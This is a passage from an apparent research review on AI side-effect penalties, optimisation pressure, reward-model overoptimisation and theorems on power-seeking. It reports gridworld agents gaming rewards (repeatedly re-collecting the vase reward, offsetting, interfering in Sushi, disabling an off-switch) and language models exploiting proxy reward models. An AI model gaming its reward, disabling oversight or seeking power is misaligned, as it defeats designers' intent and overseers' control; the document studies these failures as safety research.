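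With a discount factor of 1, a state four steps away counts as fully reachable, so the loss is zero and the agent has nothing to offset. This works only if the measure leaves out gains. After the rescue, the agent can reach the "intact" state, which is unreachable in the baseline, and a measure that includes gains counts this difference of 1 as impact. Averaged over the two states, the penalty is 0.5 per step, and the agent can remove it only by destroying the vase it has just saved. When attainable utility counted only losses, the agent avoided offsetting some of the time. This result surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who attributed it to incomplete learning.

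The inaction baseline causes offsetting, but the choice of deviation measure can hide it. Undiscounted relative reachability, which counts only losses, did well in all three worlds even with this baseline. However, it ignores every reversible change, as in the repairable vase example. For designers who want to penalise reversible changes too, Krakovna and colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline, which worked in all three worlds with both relative reachability and attainable utility.

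Krakovna later became less enthusiastic about the Vase test. She said on AXRP that in the first version the agent repeatedly pushed the vase off the belt and back on to collect the reward each time. She fixed this by arranging the squares so that the agent can never catch up with a vase it has put back on the belt. She now thinks the reward is badly designed because it rewards the agent for removing the vase, not for the vase being safe. If the agent earned points in every state where the vase is intact, it would lose those points by putting the vase back.

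This treats offsetting as a fault of the task reward rather than the impact measure. That seems fair for one vase, but as Krakovna admitted, designers would have to put more work into the reward, and impact measures were meant to spare them that work. Filan raised the example of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. People would then live longer and do all sorts of things, and it would be very hard to list all those good consequences in the reward so that the agent has no reason to undo them.

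### Why a cornered box counted the same as a movable one

In the Box world, the agent can push the box to the right and later push it back, but it then ends up on the other side of the box. The starting state includes the agent's position, so the agent can't return to it exactly, whether it pushes the box to the right or into a corner. The unreachability penalty is therefore at its maximum of 1 in both cases, so the agent takes the shorter route, which leaves the box stuck in the corner.

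An invented example shows how the other measures separate a push to the right from a push into the corner. It ignores where the agent stands and gives the box ten possible positions. The box can still reach eight of them after a push to the right, but after a push into the corner it can only stay there. With no discounting, the relative reachability penalty is 2/10 = 0.2 for the push to the right and 9/10 = 0.9 for the push into the corner, so a large enough β makes the longer route worthwhile.

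In this world, success depended only on the deviation measure. All three baselines failed with unreachability and succeeded with the other deviation measures. In Sushi, by contrast, the interference comes from the baseline.

### Goals drawn at random

Turner and colleagues ran their own comparison in five worlds. Three test for the same faults as Box, Vase and Survival. In the fourth, the agent should avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth across its path. In the fifth, the agent should let a moving pallet reach a person. The agent gets 1 point for completing the task. If it causes the side effect, the evaluation deducts 2 points, unseen by the agent, so completing the task with the side effect scores −1.

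Turner and colleagues created each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about boxes, vases or people. They used 30 goals by default, a discount factor of 0.996 and a penalty weight λ of 0.67. The agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes to learn its attainable utilities. For the next 2,000 episodes, it took the action with the highest estimated value about 80% of the time.

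The experiments tested two main versions of AUP in five gridworlds. The *model-free* version has no simulator and learns everything from experience. It got the best outcome in four worlds but failed in the one with the off-switch, because it compares action with inaction over only a single step. The other version plans nine steps ahead with a perfect simulator, and it succeeded in all five. An agent with no penalty succeeded in two. The older form of relative reachability, which used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses, succeeded in three.

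Turner and colleagues then changed one part of the planning agent at a time. The agent stopped the pallet with a starting-state baseline, put the vase back on the belt with an inaction baseline, and disabled the off-switch with a penalty on decreases only. Krakovna and colleagues found the same faults with different code and a different kind of agent, so the faults are unlikely to be quirks of one training method. Turner and colleagues also expected that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised increases as well as decreases. They therefore attributed AUP's better score to these two choices and not to its random goals.

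The most surprising result is still that as few as five random goals were enough. The invented box example may explain why. Suppose the agent is patient enough to ignore travel time and moves the box to whichever reachable position has the highest reward. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of n averages n/(n + 1). With ten positions available, the agent can expect 10/11, or 0.909 per step. After the push to the right it can expect 8/9, or 0.889, and after the push into the corner only 0.5. A random goal therefore loses about 0.02 on average from the push to the right and 0.41 from the push into the corner.

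Measuring the damage with a single goal has a one in ten chance of missing it, because the corner might be the position that scores highest under that goal. With five independent goals, the chance that all of them miss it is one in 100,000. In a tiny world, a drastic loss of options is bad for almost any goal.

In this calculation, both measures rank the corner as worse than the push to the right, but it is 4.5 times as bad under relative reachability and about 20 times as bad under the random goals. An agent that only has to choose the better route will behave the same way under either measure, but a law relating pressure to the amount of change would look quite different depending on which one we used.

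The results also depended on the discount factor and λ. At low discount factors, the model-free agent received large penalties just for moving around, because its attainable utilities mostly reflected the squares next to it. In the box world, the best discount factor was around 0.996. At values closer to 1, the agent needed more experience to learn its attainable utilities and did worse. Side effects returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues took this as support for starting with a high λ and working down, which Krakovna also advises.

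### A definition of interference

Sushi shows what interference looks like without saying what it is in general. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a formal definition. It uses a *baseline policy* π′, a default course of action such as doing nothing. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the *auxiliary reward* r_aux, the part of its reward that is supposed to discourage side effects. For any policy π, let

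W(π) = the expected value of Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(sₖ),

where sₖ is the state after k steps from the start. There is an interference incentive if some policy π has W(π) > W(π′). In other words, an agent with nothing to do should have no better option than the default.

The first version of the future-task reward, which has no baseline, creates an interference incentive, as the sandwich example from the AXRP interview shows. By default, the person eats the sandwich after one step. Suppose γ is 0.9, β is 1, and future tasks that need the sandwich uneaten are as likely as tasks that need it eaten. Each step with an uneaten sandwich then gives a reward of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.095, and each step with an eaten one gives 0.1 × (0 + 1)/2 = 0.05. An agent that lets the person eat gets 0.095 once and 0.05 from then on, for a discounted total of 0.545. An agent that takes the sandwich away gets 0.095 at every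 step, for a discounted total of 0.95.

In the second version, the agent must wait for an imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state. Letting the person eat is still worth 0.545. If the agent takes the sandwich away, tasks that need it uneaten become worthless after the first step, because the imaginary agent can't complete them. Tasks that need it eaten take one more step to complete. Each later step is therefore worth 0.1 × (0 + 0.9)/2 = 0.045, and the total is 0.5, so the agent does better by leaving the sandwich alone.

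Krakovna and colleagues prove that this holds in every deterministic environment. Suppose the real agent needs n steps to reach some future goal and the imaginary agent needs m. The value of that goal is γ raised to the larger of n and m, which is at most γᵐ. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the baseline state, so its n equals m and it gets the maximum, γᵐ, for every goal at every moment. Adding up over all goals and moments gives W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π. The proof fails in random environments because chance can affect the two agents differently, as with the sticking door.

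The experiments matched the proof. In a version of Sushi, the agent without the baseline interfered once per episode, while the agent with it never did. Neither had any side effects in Box, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, or in a puzzle about collecting two coins among two boxes. An agent with a simple reward for reversibility pushed the box into a corner in Box and left both boxes stuck in the coin puzzle. Coins disappear when taken, so the agent had already lost its reversibility reward and had no reason to keep the boxes movable.

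For these tests, Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward. Designers could do this without knowing the agent's true performance, so these successes are better evidence of practical use than those in the earlier ablation. But they were limited to very small worlds, and the exact method ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. When a neural network estimated the values instead, the agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode in that world, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward. In Sushi, the network version interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

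Filan pointed out that the definition specifies which policy should be best when there is no task, but not how to rank the others. Once the agent has a task, it will usually have to depart from the default, so what it does depends on how the other policies are ranked. Krakovna agreed. She said that in Sushi, for example, one would want to compare the different paths to the goal, but that she hadn't got very far in trying to make this precise. She called the definition the best she could come up with and "not the final answer".

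The Vase world shows that the gap matters. With no task, an agent with the future-task reward has no reason to touch the vase, so the vase breaks as it does in the baseline and there is no interference incentive. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent is given a single reward for rescuing the vase, it has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back. The same auxiliary reward therefore satisfies the definition and causes offsetting. An auxiliary reward that is always zero also satisfies the definition, because all policies are then tied, but it prevents no damage. The theorem rules out interference incentives but does not guarantee low impact.

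### Nobody varied the pressure

These experiments show fairly reliably how the design of a penalty affects the behaviour of an agent that optimises it. This is a real step towards the "theoretical understanding of bad incentives" called for in the 2019 proposal. But researchers built most of the worlds to bring out faults they already had in mind, so the results don't measure how often such faults would occur elsewhere. They also mainly recorded whether the agent did the right thing, not how much of the world it changed.

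The more serious omission, for a theory of optimisation pressure, is that the main comparisons used agents at the end of their training or with a perfect planner. Krakovna and colleagues varied the penalty weight β, and Turner and colleagues varied the discount factor, the number of auxiliary goals and the penalty weight λ. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced larger simulated worlds, also reports side effects at several penalty weights. Changing the weight changes the total an agent tries to maximise, but an agent with a β of 300 can search just as hard as one with a β of 0.1. Turner and colleagues did plot performance during training, and a more thoroughly trained agent is in a sense a stronger optimiser. However, their plot combines task success and side effects in one score and includes a change in how the agent explores, so it doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation pressure on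 impact.

A non-exhaustive search found no gridworld study that both varied optimisation pressure and measured the agent's impact on its environment. The closest was *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which varied the pressure in gridworlds and other small environments while agents pursued a *proxy*, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell as the pressure rose. The study measured how well agents did by the true reward, but not how much they changed their environment.

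Such a study would have to choose a baseline. Marklund and colleagues point out that two models of over-optimisation measure performance relative to no optimisation, while side-effects research usually measures impact relative to an agent that takes no action. These baselines differ because an agent under no optimisation pressure can still act. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the agent under the lowest pressure acts at random, and an agent moving randomly around a room may well break the vase.

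More optimisation can increase or decrease an agent's impact, depending on what the agent is optimising. Suppose an agent under no pressure picks one of the two routes at random. With the invented box numbers, its average relative reachability penalty is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. As the pressure rises, an agent with no penalty in its reward settles on the corner and its impact rises to 0.9, while an agent with a large enough penalty settles on the push to the right and its impact falls to 0.2.

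## How can optimisation pressure be measured, and what is known of its effects?

In the box example, the agent was under either no pressure or enough to determine its choice. A law relating pressure to change would also have to cover the levels in between, so it needs a way to measure pressure. The main candidate measures are based on a ranking of outcomes, resistance to disturbance, or distance from a reference policy.

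### The share of outcomes that rank as high

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a unit in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that looks only at results. Rank all possible outcomes by the optimiser's preferences, then find the share that rank at least as high as the outcome it achieved. The optimisation power in bits is

log₂(1 / share).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves the share. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the share becomes the probability of doing at least this well by default.

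To use the formula, one has to know what the optimiser prefers. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, a mind that wanted exactly that sequence would count as having exerted 30 bits of optimisation, and we could imagine such a mind for any sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is that we should assume a mind with certain preferences only if doing so shortens our description of future events by more than it takes to describe the mind. He conceded that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, and offered the measure as a standard for rougher methods to approximate.

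Measuring optimisation pressure also requires knowing the default probabilities, which a commenter on the review called "the entire problem, basically". A taco is harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so getting one in the desert represents more bits, and somebody has to work out how many more. Researchers who design impact measures face the same difficulty when they choose a baseline.

The formula also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. To correct this, the review replaces the share of outcomes with a share of the default expected utility, measured upwards from the worst outcome. But then the score depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if it can never happen. Suppose two outcomes worth 0 and 1 are equally likely by default, and the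 agent achieves the better one. All the utility above the minimum comes from that outcome, so the share is 1 and the agent gets 0 bits. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000, the agent gets almost 1 bit for the same achievement.

It is also unclear whether bits measure pressure at all. The commenter who raised the taco example also imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the first scores vastly more bits. A reader of Yudkowsky's post proposed distinguishing *power*, which we can observe from outside in the results, from *effort* or *pressure*, which depends on how the optimiser searches and how many rounds it runs. The 2019 proposal would fit either meaning.

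### A target reached despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way. This definition uses neither preferences nor default probabilities.

Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly moves the guess a little in the direction that lowers (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new value and arrives at the answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. Flint says all basins have edges, and the edges of this one are closer than his description of the program suggests. With the step size in his code, a guess of −1 leads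 to minus the square root of two, and from a guess of 100 the values diverge.

Flint treats the builders, materials and building site as one system. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning. He doesn't need to separate the thing that optimises from the thing it acts on, which is useful for cases like a growing tree.

Some systems optimise more strongly than others in this sense. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley even if someone pushes it, but a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. This ranks systems in clear cases but doesn't give a number. To compare a system that withstands ten kinds of small disturbance with one that withstands a single huge one, we would have to decide how much each disturbance counts.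 We also have to choose the target set and say in what sense it is small.

A strong optimising system in Flint's sense could have any amount of side effects. A robot that reaches the far door however often people rearrange the furniture is a strong optimising system whether or not it breaks a vase on the way, unless the target configurations specify an intact vase. A good thermostat keeps a room's temperature nearly constant despite open windows and cold nights. It has little impact compared with the room's starting state, but a lot compared with an unheated room.

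### Distance from a reference policy

Machine-learning researchers usually measure pressure by how far an optimised policy has moved from a *reference policy*, such as the same language model before training on a reward. Their measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the reference policy π₀ and the optimised policy π each choose a whole plan at random with certain probabilities, it is

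K = the average, over plans chosen by π, of ln(π(plan) / π₀(plan)).

The divergence K is 0 when the two policies are identical. If π always chooses a plan that π₀ would choose one time in ten, K is ln 10, or about 2.3 *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

The simplest way to apply pressure is *best-of-n sampling*: draw n plans from the reference policy and carry out the one with the highest reward. Its divergence follows from n alone. Give each plan a rank q between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of the plans the reference policy would produce. Under the reference policy, all ranks are equally likely. The best of n plans has a rank below q only if all n do, which has probability qⁿ, so the rank q is n·qⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

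K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

provided no two plans tie.

In an invented version of the room with the vase, a broken vase counts as an impact of 0.5, its relative reachability score. Suppose the tenth of plans with the highest reward all break the vase, perhaps because they are the shortest, and the rest don't. The best of n plans breaks it if at least one of the n comes from that top tenth, which has probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 0.10 for one plan, 0.65 for ten and 0.995 for fifty. In a second room, only the top tenth spare the vase, so the probability of breaking it is 0.9ⁿ.

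| Plans drawn | Divergence (bits) | Average power in Yudkowsky's sense (bits) | Expected impact if the top tenth break the vase | Expected impact if only the top tenth spare it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 0.003 |

The two measures of pressure differ even here. Yudkowsky's formula gives a randomly chosen plan 1.4 bits on average, because such a plan usually beats some of the others. But under either measure, the same pressure raises the impact tenfold in one room and almost eliminates it in the other, so pressure alone does not determine impact, as was also true of the box.

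The missing information is how impact varies with rank. If plans of rank q have an average impact of I(q), then the expected impact of the best of n plans is the average of I(q), with each rank weighted by n·qⁿ⁻¹. As n grows, the weight shifts towards the top ranks and expected impact approaches that of the best plan, but it can rise and fall along the way. If the plans that break the vase are those ranked between 0.80 and 0.95, expected impact rises from 0.075 for one plan to 0.25 for the best of ten, then falls to 0.04 for the best of fifty. A theory of optimisation pressure would therefore have to predict the shape of I from the reward and the environment, or at least show which shapes are common over many rewards. Theorems about power-seeking are relevant to which shapes are common.

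KL divergence also doesn't put different methods of optimising on a common scale. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect. Best-of-n stays close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy of the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because a policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them by the score being optimised, but that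 score has no common unit across different goals.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out what happens when an agent optimises an incomplete goal as far as it can (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020).

In their model, a state s of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person's true utility U depends on all L attributes, while the robot's proxy depends on only some of them. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually raises the proxy to its maximum, or without limit if it has no maximum. The person can change the world only through the robot.

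Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. The person cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use only revenue and engagement as the proxy. In the simulation, true utility first rose, then levelled off and fell. The same eventually happened with every other pair of attributes.

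Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can fall below 0. True utility is the sum of the four, so it starts at 16. The best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20, and the robot may well pass through it while raising revenue and engagement. But it doesn't stop there, because it can raise the proxy further by taking resources from diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a true utility of about 14.1.

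Their first theorem generalises the last step. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't have been final.

Gains elsewhere could make up for low values of the omitted attributes, and the second theorem gives the condition under which they can't. For every level of utility, the states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and are at least that good must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to states that either violate the constraint or are worse than that level. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, as long as at least one omitted attribute can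 fall far enough. The theorem also shows that there is no such guarantee without compactness. Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition, given some technical assumptions about the utility function and C. Each further unit of resources spent on revenue then adds less, until the gain no longer makes up for what the community loses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then consider a robot that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. They define its proxy as the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values. The proxy and the true utility are equal in every state the robot can reach, so raising one raises the other. In the invented example, diversity and well-being stay at 6. Their squares use up 72 of the 100, so the robot can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.74 each. The total is 19.5, well above the 14.1 from unrestricted optimisation and close to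 the maximum of 20.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for impact measures in the work on proxies, but it relies on three favourable assumptions. The first is that the robot can hold a large set of attributes constant although nobody has listed them for it, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as difficult. The second is that its designers have got the trade-offs between the remaining attributes right. The third is that nothing changes unless the robot changes it, so leaving attributes "as it found them" is the same as leaving them "as they would have been without it". Once people change things too, the two differ, and the robot has a reason to interfere, as in the sushi experiments.

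### When maximising a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm because it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

In a simple example that satisfies compactness, two features x and y, perhaps happiness and beauty, are both at least 0, true utility is x + y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Optimising a proxy that counts only x raises x to about 4.25 and leaves y at 0, so utility is about 4.25. That is worse than before if both features began at 3, for a utility of 6, but better if both began at 2, for a utility of 4. The theorem guarantees a disaster only if y can fall far enough, and here y can't fall below 0. Compactness alone is therefore not enough to show that optimising the proxy makes things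 worse than they were.

The compactness assumption is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound, and proxy optimisation can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we map x + y into the range between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of states the same. The robot behaves as before and the person would still regret the same outcomes, but compactness no longer holds.

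Neth proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is best by true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state, by the first theorem. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is now above its lowest value and every possible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present state. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. In the example, Actual Balance holds when both features start at 3 but not when both start at 2.

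Both conditions require less information about values than compactness does. Actual Balance requires knowing only which states are better than the present one, not by how much. Minimal Balance requires knowing only which states are best. Neth also defines two measures of loss. The *ideal proxy loss* compares the result with the best possible state and is about 2.4 in the example. The *actual proxy loss* compares the result with the starting state and is about 1.75 if both features start at 3, or −0.25 (a gain) if they start at 2.

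Actual Balance seems plausible for many real proxies. In Neth's example, a university department that counts publications may gain at first if its members write more papers of slightly less importance. If they push importance to its minimum and publish endless variations on one paper, no number of publications makes up for the loss. The theorem concerns only the end of this process, so it does not show whether a real department would go that far. Neth acknowledges that it does not address how quickly the damage comes, and that in the model only the optimiser changes anything.

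His most practical remedy is to stop optimising when true utility begins to fall, then look for a better proxy. Somebody must notice the fall and attribute it correctly, but people use a proxy because true utility is hard to measure. The fall may also be delayed or have another cause.

Neth's first theorem predicts what an optimiser does to the omitted attributes, and one can apply it without knowing how much anyone minds the change. Balance then implies that the change is harmful. The first theorem therefore already resembles a small part of the proposed theory, although it describes only unlimited pressure and covers only attributes that someone has thought to list.

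### The first fitted curves

The best data on intermediate levels of pressure come from language models. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of a language model's responses, train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their choices, and then optimise the language model to get high scores from the reward model. These scores are a proxy for what people want.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a proxy for human judgement. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and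 tracked how the gold score changed.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Writing x for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants that differ between methods and proxies, they fitted

gold score gained by best-of-n = x · (a − b·x),

gold score gained by reinforcement learning = x · (a − b·ln x).

The first curve peaks at x = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that value. Because x is the square root of the divergence, a best-of-n optimiser loses all its gains when the divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning the fall is slower, and the gains are lost at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak.

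Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then tested it on up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well. With larger proxies, b got smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

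They think the two constants reflect different versions of Goodhart's law. If the proxy is the truth plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for favourable noise, so the gain is smaller than the proxy suggests but never becomes a loss. They therefore attribute the fall mostly to the proxy being wrong about unusual responses. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true of its training examples, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

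The true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, so a rise followed by a fall is far from universal. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not describe systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

### What later work has changed

Some developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods. They replaced the gold score with the share of comparisons that a model's responses won, as judged by GPT-4. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Penalising long answers didn't remove the overoptimisation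 and may have made it worse, so length doesn't fully explain it.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With a divergence of at most K and a proxy trained on M comparisons, the average gain in true reward over the reference policy is at most

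σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The limit comes from both the divergence and the data. A policy that stays close to the reference can't move the average reward far. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data give no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the response with the highest reward among those 2pM. If the rewards are draws from a normal distribution, that maximum grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

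A quick check suggests the divergence limit is fairly tight. For the best of ten responses, K is 1.40 and the limit is 1.67σ, while selecting by true reward would gain 1.54σ on average.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could support. For the smallest proxy and noiseless comparisons, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. If the peak were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%.

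The exact form is less certain than it appears from these figures. In the same test, plain ln M explained 99.0%, and it explained slightly more than its square root did when the comparisons were noisy. For the larger proxies with noiseless comparisons, the square root predicted better by a statistically significant margin. The results support steeply diminishing returns from extra data more strongly than they support either formula over the other.

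The theory also explains only part of what Gao and colleagues observed: why the gain rises with the square root of the divergence and why it must stop rising, but not why it falls. In the proofs, the proxy that comes close to the limit is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimising that estimate harder never reduces the expected true reward, so the curve levels off. For the curve to fall, the proxy must estimate the true reward less well than the data allow, as trained reward models evidently do. The tests also concerned the height of the peak for a given amount of data, and they again used a model in place of human judges.

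Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, who defined catastrophic performance relative to a world without the agent, report the most pessimistic recent result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They study an agent that uses a proxy to select from a very large number of outcomes. As Aouad and colleagues summarise it, the agent's performance is catastrophic with high probability. Part of the proof sets a minimum on the information that the proxy must carry about the true reward. As in the newer scaling law, the effect of pressure therefore depends on how much the designers have managed to tell the agent.

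### From lost reward to a changed environment

All these curves show how much reward or utility an optimiser gains and loses. The proposed theory would measure how much the environment changes, and either can change without the other. For example, a language model that becomes long-winded under optimisation pressure loses gold score without affecting anything outside the conversation, while a robot that breaks a vase nobody wanted changes the room irreversibly without making anyone worse off.

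Some of the mathematics does carry over. In the proof by Aouad and colleagues, the limit from divergence depends only on how widely the reward varies under the reference policy. It doesn't matter that the quantity is a reward. For an impact score that always lies between 0 and h, the same argument, with a standard result about bounded quantities, gives

change in expected impact ≤ (h/2) · √(2K),

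in either direction. This is a general law connecting pressure with impact, and it holds in every environment. In the rooms with the vase, h is 0.5 and the best of ten plans has a K of 1.40, so expected impact can't change by more than 0.42. It rose by 0.28 in the first room and fell by 0.28 in the second.

The law rules nothing out once K exceeds 2 nats, because the limit is then larger than h. Best-of-n sampling reaches 2 nats at about 20 plans. Divergence also adds up over a task, so an agent that departs from its reference policy by only 0.01 nats at each step accumulates 10 nats after a thousand steps.

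Even a small divergence from the reference policy gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster once in a million runs. A policy only 1 nat away could cause it in nearly one run in ten, if all the difference between the two policies went into making that disaster likelier. Best-of-n sampling with six plans is also about 1 nat from the reference, but it can raise the probability to six in a million at most, because at least one of the six plans has to contain the disaster. Two optimisers at the same distance from the same policy can therefore differ more than ten-thousandfold in how likely they are to cause a particular harm.

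Measuring I(q), the average impact of plans at each rank, would be more informative. For best-of-n sampling this would take fairly little compute, because researchers could draw one large pool of plans from a reference policy, record the reward and impact of each, and use that pool to calculate the expected impact for every smaller n. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. already estimate reward curves this way. The results might not carry over to reinforcement learning, which can find plans that the reference policy would almost never produce.

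## What do the theorems about power-seeking add?

Whether optimisation pressure raises or lowers an agent's impact depends on what the highest-ranked plans do, and the ranking changes with the goal. A general theory would be easier to build if the highest-ranked plans had something in common across many goals. Turner and several co-authors have proved that for most goals, in a sense they define exactly, the best plan keeps the agent's options open.

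### From impact to power

These theorems grew out of the work on AUP. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) says he set out to understand how agents affect the world and cause side effects. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which led him to ask when an agent's environment gives it a reason to gain ability.

To answer that, he needed a definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, adopted one from philosophy: power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives people power in this sense, and physical restraint takes it away. For an agent in state s, they define

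POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, which gives every state a number, and the average is over a probability distribution of reward functions that the researcher chooses. V_R(s) is the attainable utility of R, the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its present state whatever it does next. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

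Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room that the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a hallway, and at the next step the agent must enter one of three rooms and stay there for good. The rewards for the hallway and the four rooms are independent random numbers, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

In the left room the agent has no choices, so its POWER is the average of one random number, 1/2. In the hallway it can pick the best of three rooms, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three such numbers, 3/4. A very patient agent, with γ close to 1, goes right whenever the best of the four rooms is on the right. Each room is equally likely to be the best, so this happens for three quarters of reward draws.

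The two results of 3/4 measure different things and are equal only because the rewards are evenly spread. If high rewards are more common, so that a reward falls below x with probability x², POWER is 2/3 in the left room and 6/7 in the hallway, but the patient agent still goes right in 3/4 of the reward draws.

The share of draws for which the agent goes right also depends on its patience. With evenly spread rewards, that share is 1/2 + γ/4. It is 0.5 for an agent that looks only one step ahead, because the hallway is as likely as the left room to have the higher reward, and it rises to 0.725 at γ = 0.9.

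### The symmetry theorem

People don't usually choose an agent's rewards at random, so a result that required random rewards would have limited use. Turner and colleagues instead start with any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, a set they call an *orbit*. If the four rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order, the orbit contains 24 arrangements. The best room is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18.

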